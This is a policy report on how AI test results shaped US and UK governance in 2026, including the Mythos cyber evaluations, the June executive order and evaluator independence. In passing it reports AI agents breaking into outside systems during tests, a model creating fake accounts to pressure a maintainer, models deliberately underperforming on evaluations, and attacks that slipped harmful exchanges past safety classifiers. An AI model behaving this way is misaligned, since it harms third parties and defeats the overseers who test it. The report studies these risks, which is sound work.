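The US Center and Britain's AI Security Institute have to ask developers for models to test, whereas the European Commission can order a developer to hand one over. The US government once had slightly more leverage because President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the largest models to share certain safety results (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The government still had agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the Center's predecessor in August 2024, and the Center has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

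### What the testers receive and what they can do with a bad result

The 2024 agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other leading developers. On 5 May 2026 the Center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The current agreements also support testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS.

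There is no public rule for what happens when a model does badly. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration disclosed neither the terms of the agreements nor any controls it would impose in response to test results.

Companies can still make voluntary improvements quickly. In 2025 the Center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the model could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

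The same account describes the British institute's work on biological misuse. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning of the monitor that blocks content. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers.

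Anthropic gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers attacked early versions of the classifiers that block help with weapons. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them, and Anthropic restructured the system instead of blocking only that attack.

These accounts come from companies that want voluntary testing to look effective, and companies seldom publish the findings they decided to ignore. But the findings plausibly caused the fixes, since each was a working attack that engineers could reproduce, block and then retry. The Institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside targets was much harder to act on, because it described a tendency rather than a specific fault they could repair.

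### The cyber results of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the general public. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported results from two kinds of test. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

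The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

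The Institute limited its claims because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The results showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections rather than on the control systems.

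A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Chance could easily explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because even one completed attack proves that the model can do it.

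The Institute also tracks how long models' cyber abilities take to double. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the Institute's estimate fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

### How far the results prompted the order

In April, after a White House briefing, Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He warned them that models like Mythos could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sarkariforms republished as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned bank executives too. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent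 has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent also worried that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was responding too slowly.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that the White House was studying an executive order. Under the process he described, companies would release a model that might create vulnerabilities only after it had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". He called Mythos the first of these models and said "it's incumbent on us to build a system" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

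Hassett's remarks are strong evidence that Mythos influenced the order, but Mythos did not start the policy work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said a security testing framework was being developed before Mythos appeared. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also says Mythos accelerated existing efforts. Under the earlier framework, the Pentagon would have led safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments deploy. The final order covers models intended for any user, so Mythos probably broadened the plan as well as speeding it up.

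It is also unclear how much any particular test result mattered. In these remarks, the officials mentioned Mythos and its abilities, but no score from the Center or the British institute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have pointed to GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If benchmark scores had caused the alarm, GPT-5.5 might have caused just as much, although officials were already worried when it appeared. Mythos also came with a claim that it had found severe flaws in software almost everyone uses, and its developer was declining to sell it widely. Both facts were easier for a politician to understand than a benchmark score.

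The official documents don't settle the question. The White House order refers only to "new national security considerations" that advanced AI introduces. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model or test result.

Political bargaining determined much of what the order required. According to CIO Dive, Trump abruptly decided on 21 May not to sign a version with a review period of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some advisers considered too long. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser and former White House AI czar, secured a 30-day review period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed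 for a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

Without Mythos, the administration would probably still have produced some rules for testing the AI that governments use. But it probably would not have set up a review of unreleased commercial models by June, because it had opposed that kind of oversight for more than a year.

### How the order works

Section 3 of the order sets out a process for models with advanced cyber abilities:

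1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

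The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days. The order doesn't say how long partners should have access before the public does. The review period is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives as an example of enough time for an evaluation.

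A model with a high score becomes a covered model, which leads to government access and a head start for defenders, but Section 3 doesn't authorise anyone to delay its release or require a fix. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The order therefore deals with dangerous models mainly by protecting their potential targets.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

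### A voluntary review with export controls behind it

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the public version of the newer Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in practice the whole public lost access.

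Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, and said the government had requested this. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not think government control over access should be the norm in the long run. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

These interventions changed who could use particular models, which the order itself could not do, but they are very hard to trace to an evaluation. In early August, five Democratic senators were still asking what standards the White House used and what had justified the controls on Anthropic, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. The government may have had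 excellent test results for both models, but outsiders can't check whether it did or whether it held both companies to the same standard.

The controls also affect how voluntary the review is. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without relying on a statute, and the order invokes none. A developer can therefore decline the review, but it knows the government has already used a different power to take a rival's model away from the public. Both the progressive Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, call the result de facto licensing.

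Two interventions in one month are little evidence of a permanent system. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger complaint is that no published rules, disclosure requirements or clear way to challenge decisions in court limit how a president might use this power. It gives the example of a president who blocks one company's model while approving a competitor's.

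### Criticism of the framework, and the official response

Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House meeting on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. More than ten companies attended. Gao reports that the White House would disclose the details only to those companies, and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

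The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and there has been no public sign of it since. A coalition from the left and right has asked for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that wasn't at the meeting has to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

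The White House has said little in reply. In August an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports, and the White House would not say whether it would publish it. The June fact sheet, which predates this complaint, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

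There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because this stops developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning which abilities the government fears most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when the time runs out. The government could answer all three questions without revealing anything about the test, so the argument for a secret benchmark doesn't justify hiding the procedure.

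The order does not make clear who sets the standard for covered models and who decides which models meet it. It tells several departments to develop the benchmark and determine the threshold, then says that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) will make "such a determination", which could refer to the threshold, to the decision about each model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director does both, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. The framework may settle the matter, which is another reason to publish it.

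The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres don't depend on developers for money, which is an advantage over most outside evaluators. The centres would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, and several already work closely with the agencies they would be checking. Published criteria for partners would be easier to introduce and would limit favouritism directly.

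The review exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). From a safety perspective, this is backwards. Review before release matters more for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have downloaded. The administration also wants to help American open-source developers compete with Chinese ones. Cairncross told reporters in July that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

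According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the Center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Some of the resistance came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for publication to resume in a letter quoted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He said the Center's findings of serious security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Publishing results is one of the few ways a testing body with no power over developers can get anyone to act.

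### Proposals to make testing binding

AI companies disagree about what should replace or supplement these agreements. Gao reports that by August, Anthropic wanted mandatory tests, independent assessment and a government power to block high-risk models from being deployed. Google preferred an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary audits. OpenAI wanted one national standard to replace state laws. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed restricting models too early.

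In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators two or three times as long as the June order does, while they could still affect the next model.

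Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Amodei's company, Anthropic, would certainly find it easier than a new competitor to pay for assessments and host evaluators, and a compulsory wait could help whoever was ahead when it began. But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public. Sacks's objection is a reason for having someone other than Anthropic draft the thresholds, and for exempting small developers until their models become dangerous. The voluntary framework that Sacks helped to secure raises a similar concern, since the companies that have read it are mostly large.

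The larger gap in the plan is evidence. A power to block training needs a standard of proof, and evaluators would often have to judge an unfinished model. Cyber tests could probably support a decision to block training, but tests for hidden goals could not yet.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

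This order of events is defensible because most of the leading developers are American, and a British law they disliked could lead them to release models in Britain late or stop sharing them with the Institute. But agreeing on principles among the G20 could take years, and principles alone would not let the Institute demand a model. Until Parliament passes a law, the Institute must keep relying on the developers' cooperation, even when they dislike its findings.

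### Why hacking drew a federal order and deception did not

The administration had evidence of deception when it finished its framework. Gao notes that shortly before the August meeting, Britain's AI Security Institute warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also confirmed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Yet testing under the order measures only cyber ability, and no federal order on deception has followed.

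Better evidence about hacking is surely part of the explanation, because an attack is easier to confirm than strategic deception, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the British institute's July incident, a model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and investigators could establish that without knowing what the model believed. The EU's Code and California's SB 53 also cover deception, so other governments found the evidence good enough to require testing or reporting.

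Having an agency already responsible for a risk may also matter. Vance could name banks, hospitals and water plants as possible victims, and the Treasury and the government's cyber agencies were already responsible for protecting them. No agency has an equivalent responsibility for models that lie. But a responsible agency was not enough, because the order sets no threshold for biological or chemical weapons, even though existing agencies deal with both and the Center tests models for both. Biology also lacked a demonstration as clear as Mythos, even after the randomised trial with novices.

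The government also had its own use for a model that finds software flaws. Before the order, officials had pressed for federal agencies to get access to Mythos so they could test their own networks. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Officials get no such benefit from a model that deceives. The government's own use for the models explains why so much of the order concerns access and network defence, but not why the government then took Fable away from the public.

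Politics also mattered. The administration had campaigned against Biden's AI safety policies, and Goldman reports that the new push emphasised immediate national security over existential danger. Officials could present hacking as a security problem more easily than a model's hidden goals. Britain's experience suggests that American politics isn't the only obstacle. Its government supports AI safety research and publishes findings about deception, but has not based binding rules on them either. The comparison is weak, though, because Britain has no binding rules for models' cyber abilities either.

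The most important difference may be in the available remedies. The order gives engineers time to patch software before attackers get the model. An official who learns that a model may have a hidden goal has no comparable fix to require, and would have to choose between more monitoring and stopping the release.

A single order can't show how much each of these differences contributed. But the differences suggest that a finding about deception would be most likely to prompt federal action if it involved an identifiable victim, records proving that the model's statement was false, and an affordable remedy. An agent that lied to a bank about a payment would meet those conditions much better than a probe's score on a laboratory model.

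Deception may also affect federal testing indirectly. The classified benchmark can identify a dangerous model only if the model performs as well as it can, and OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that monitors can't guarantee this. An agency that sees a low cyber score therefore needs to know whether the model deliberately underperformed. A validated method for detecting this would be useful under the existing order, even if the federal government never issues an order about deception.

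## What speeds and what blocks uptake

Among the cases described so far, the time from a finding to a decision ranged from one working day to nine years.

| Case | Finding | First use | Rule or decision | Lag from finding to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | Within one business day | OpenAI's repair of the product | One business day |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability | 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 (monitoring inside OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 (restricted release) | 27 days |
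| Claude Mythos Preview's cyber ability | 7 April 2026 (announcement) | 7 April 2026 (Anthropic limits access) | 2 June 2026 (White House order) | 8 weeks |
| Criteria for a sound evaluation | November 2024 | 19 December 2024 (draft EU Code) | July 2025 (final Code) | 8 months, and 21 months to enforcement powers |
| Inaccuracy of polygraph screening | October 2002 | September 2003 (plan to test fewer staff) | September 2006 (new rules) | 4 years |
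| Skin allergy tests without animals | 2012 | 2017 (work on a guideline) | June 2021 (OECD guideline) | 9 years |
| Probes for deception | 2025 | 2026 (retests at the AI Security Institute) | None | Still open |

Seven cases can't show how long uptake usually takes. Six of them ended in a decision, and ignored findings seldom leave a datable record. The lags are also measured from different starting points. The lag for the skin tests would be less than half as long if measured from when work on the guideline began, and Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before announcing it.

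The table also can't show what caused faster uptake, because the fast cases differ from the slow ones in many ways at once. They are recent, they concern hacking, and engineers could easily confirm the findings. In the two fastest cases, a developer could also act on its own product without waiting for a committee or a law. An outside researcher with a new deception probe doesn't have the model and can't change its release.

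### Access to the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received a model's internals, its chain of thought, its training data or even basic documents about its training. Developers decided what to share, and the EU's Code still provides for access to activations only "as appropriate". A white-box method can therefore pass every check on open models without being used on closed ones.

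Limited access weakens ordinary tests too. In comments on the European Commission's access powers, the Future of Life Institute (2026) quoted METR's warning that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that outsiders usually tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be one of the evaluators it recommends, but its point about timing holds regardless.

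Outside evaluators' access began to widen in the autumn of 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

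METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement gives one evaluator access to the evidence but does little to make its findings reproducible. An official who trusts METR can use its conclusions, but other researchers can't check how METR reached them.

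OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. One of the partners is Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals. If Goodfire gets activations from an unreleased model and can publish its findings, developers of white-box methods will have a way to show whether their methods work on unreleased models, which they have lacked so far.

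### Contracts that forbid testing

Customers could also test AI systems, unless their contracts forbid it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of the product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more leverage than it expected, or that the clause was boilerplate. The second explanation is more worrying, because customers with fewer lawyers would then be signing the same clause without noticing. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how common such clauses are.

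American federal agencies have more protection. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2025 requires their AI contracts to support regular independent evaluation and forbids terms that prevent an agency from "internally disclosing" a vendor's test results. The guidance is unclear about whether an outside evaluator working for the agency counts as internal. Ho and colleagues want Congress to settle such questions by making bans on testing unenforceable in contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety.

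Removing the ban would not guarantee a useful test. US Customs and Border Protection uses a predictive system to flag travellers and cargo that may be a threat. The Department of Homeland Security reported that the system exceeded its target on every performance measure, including uptime and the value of the narcotics it helped seize, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false positives. The department was free to measure both, so the obstacle was a reporting rule that let it choose its own measures.

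### Who pays the evaluator

Developers usually choose and pay their outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. An evaluator that wants another contract from a developer has a similar reason to be lenient.

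The comparison is only a warning, because Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations themselves, give no figures for leniency among AI evaluators. A bank also needed the rating to sell its product, while most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. A developer that expects a bad result may therefore find it simpler not to commission the test.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, which found that many evaluators share social networks and ways of thinking about risk with developers' staff. Recusing people who own shares won't fix that. An evaluator with no financial interest could still overlook a danger because everyone they know considers it unlikely.

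Most testing doesn't involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of developers' internal teams, which third parties can "complement and support". Internal teams are quick because they already have access to the model, but the company decides which of their results anyone else sees.

A company can mislead people without falsifying anything by reporting only its best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). If 27 variants are equally good and each score has some random error, the best score will on average be too high by about twice the typical error. A developer that tries several deception tests and reports only the most reassuring one gains a similar advantage. It can avoid suspicion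 by naming the test beforehand or publishing all the results.

### Staff and money

The American Center has a budget of $10 million a year, and it has to keep up with frequent model releases. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers average about two months between releases. If each of the five companies with testing agreements kept to that pace, the Center would receive about 30 models a year. Spending its entire budget on them would allow about $330,000 per model. At 20 business days per model, it would need to run two or three evaluations at all times. It could skip minor updates, but someone would first have to check which updates were minor.

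Britain's Institute has several times as much money as the Center and has published far more about models' abilities in 2026. But a larger budget would not have prevented the pause in the Center's publications. Funding does much more to increase the number and quality of tests than to make anyone act on them.

Other public bodies have even less capacity. The US Treasury employs over 100,000 people but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff, according to Ho and colleagues. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a central federal unit, completed more than 120 evaluations across agencies from 2015 onward but no longer exists.

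Researchers outside the richest countries may be able to design a test but not run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the test, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

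Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who controlled a test's design were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the computing power, funding and model access. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, if Kenya wanted to know whether a new model was better at fraud in Kiswahili, it might have to ask another country to test it.

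### How competition wears out a test

Better access and funding would not remove the competitive pressures on AI testing. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay from summer 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that these pressures shape the tests used to oversee AI as well as the products. Developers need good scores to attract customers and investors, so they train towards whatever the tests reward, which raises scores whether or not the model has become safer.

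This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. They argue that the problem is worse in AI, because a model can learn to behave differently during a test without any engineer intending it.

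Running a test does not normally change a model's weights, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on, with no human in between. A developer has to choose to train the model on the test, on similar tasks or on the results. This leaves more room for prevention than they allow, for example by withholding the questions from the developer. Withholding the questions doesn't help, however, when a model recognises that it is in a test it has never seen.

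Their argument implies that getting a method adopted can make it less reliable. Once a release depends on a deception probe, the developer has a strong reason to train models that score well on it, and the original validation may no longer apply. A regulator who adopts a method should therefore find out whether the developer has used it in training, which accuracy figures can't show.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

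Dave and colleagues built a simulation to study these pressures. It contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 rounds, each representing a month, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Language models make the strategic decisions for developers, investors and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

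Each simulated AI system has six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weights them differently. The researchers measured the gap between a system's published score and how well it served the customers whose needs most resembled the benchmark. They then replaced public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weights developers can't see.

In the runs with language models, the gap shrank on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The explanation is that the private versions weighted the abilities somewhat differently. Suppose a system scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge, and the public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35:

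0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605

If the private version gives knowledge only 0.45 and reasoning 0.55, the score rises to 0.665. The system knows no more medicine than before.

The researchers set the weights by hand and built this difference into the simulation. The consistent pattern disappeared when the private versions kept the public weights. The researchers did not check whether real private benchmarks differ in this way, and they offer the result as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is useful because it shows that a secret test can measure something different from the public test it replaces. An agency with a classified benchmark, such as the American benchmark for cyber ability, could check this by comparing its rankings with those from tests that outsiders can inspect.

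The simulation gives much weaker evidence about evaluators that take money from developers. In one experiment, developers could buy extra submissions and early access to new benchmarks. The gap between scores and customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01, but only two runs used language models. The market became less concentrated in those two runs but tended to become more concentrated in 30 rule-based runs. Neither the wider gap nor the change in concentration is firm enough to guide policy.

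### The benchmark ceiling

Tests also wear out because models improve. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), *The Benchmark Ceiling*, each question's power to tell the best models apart is:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't distinguish between them. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and represents how much developers have seen the question or trained for it. As c rises, easy questions stop being informative and evaluators have to replace them with harder ones.

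Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of replacement benchmarks rises ever more steeply, because few experts can write questions at the edge of what models can do. They also argue that private organisations will spend too little on them, because a producer captures only a fraction of a valid benchmark's value to society. The producer stops investing when the next dollar would return less than a dollar to itself, even if it would return several to everyone else.

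Their evidence on cost comes from more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a commercial platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. Relative to workers' usual hourly pay, the hardest quarter of tasks paid about 28 percentage points more than the easiest quarter. This shows that harder work pays more, but not that the price of good test questions rises ever faster as models improve, since the data cover many kinds of task and don't track the cost of a benchmark over time.

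Some tests can also stay useful after models score near the maximum. When OpenAI updated ExploitBench with recent software flaws, nobody had to invent harder questions, and a computer could check whether an attack worked. Deception tests are harder to update because they lack a ground truth for whether a model is deceiving, and paying experts to write harder questions would not supply one.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that an evaluator keep its current test questions secret but publish who wrote them, how it checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. Outsiders could then judge whether to trust the results. Under the US framework for testing cyber ability, both the questions and the procedure are secret.

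### Legal protection for researchers

People who test AI models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which experts called for legal protections for outside evaluators. These protections, known as a "safe harbour", would cover anyone who tests in good faith and reports problems responsibly.

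Protecting researchers who look for flaws in AI models would place very little burden on the public. The burden would fall on developers, who can't always tell whether someone attacking their model is a researcher or a criminal. A rule could reduce that burden by requiring researchers to register or to report flaws privately first. There is no good evidence yet on how many more flaws such protection would reveal.

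Even a very successful safe harbour would do little for probes, which need a model's activations. A safe harbour protects people who use the access they already have, and for a proprietary model that access doesn't include activations. Researchers who look for ways around a model's safeguards would benefit most.

### Money that developers don't control

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 without choosing their reviewers. Accounting is a less exact precedent, because American companies pay a levy for the board that inspects auditors but still hire the auditors themselves.

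The best evidence that independent auditors report more truthfully comes from outside AI. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The experiment changed who assigned the auditors, who paid them and how inspectors checked their work, so it supports the combination more than any one change. A chemical reading from a chimney is also easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI model has a hidden goal.

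A compulsory fund needs legislation, and several of the bodies in the proposal don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to bid for each job with a detailed plan, and the bidding could take up most of the time available before a release. The administrator could avoid this delay by approving a panel of evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation. Voluntary funding is quicker to arrange but easier to lose. Meta set up a trust with $130 million for the board that reviews its content decisions, and the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

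### Accredited evaluators

Several American states have started to regulate evaluators before anyone has agreed on what makes a good one. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official recognition as AI verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the state doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies.

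Accreditation could exclude incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but it can't make an unreliable method reliable. An accredited evaluator could run a deception probe exactly as intended and still miss most of the lies. Official status can even do harm if people take it as proof of quality. For example, the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities had government designation.

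Strict independence rules can exclude or displace experienced evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that rotating evaluators disrupts continuity because each new team has to learn the developer's systems. It also describes excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer as impractical. Requiring disclosure and limiting current financial ties would sacrifice less expertise. Nobody yet knows whether accreditation improves AI evaluations, since none of these schemes has run long enough to show results.

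### Shared test software

Sharing software is probably the easiest of the four remedies, and it needs no new law. The AI Security Institute presented an "Engineering Playbook" for evaluators at a meeting of the international network in Seoul in 2026. If evaluators use the same tools, a second team can repeat a test without rebuilding it, and a developer can adopt an outsider's method with much less work. The main burden is maintaining the tools, but a single mistake can also spread to everyone who uses them. The released code for an early deception probe, for example, contained a wrong threshold, though releasing the code also allowed Cooney and colleagues to find the error.

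Over three joint tests by government institutes, Kenya moved from labelling data to designing tasks, so working within a shared system may have helped it contribute more. But it still has no documented role in running the models. To run a model, an institute needs computing power and permission to use the model, which software does not provide.

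## Re-testing, repairing and withdrawing methods already in use

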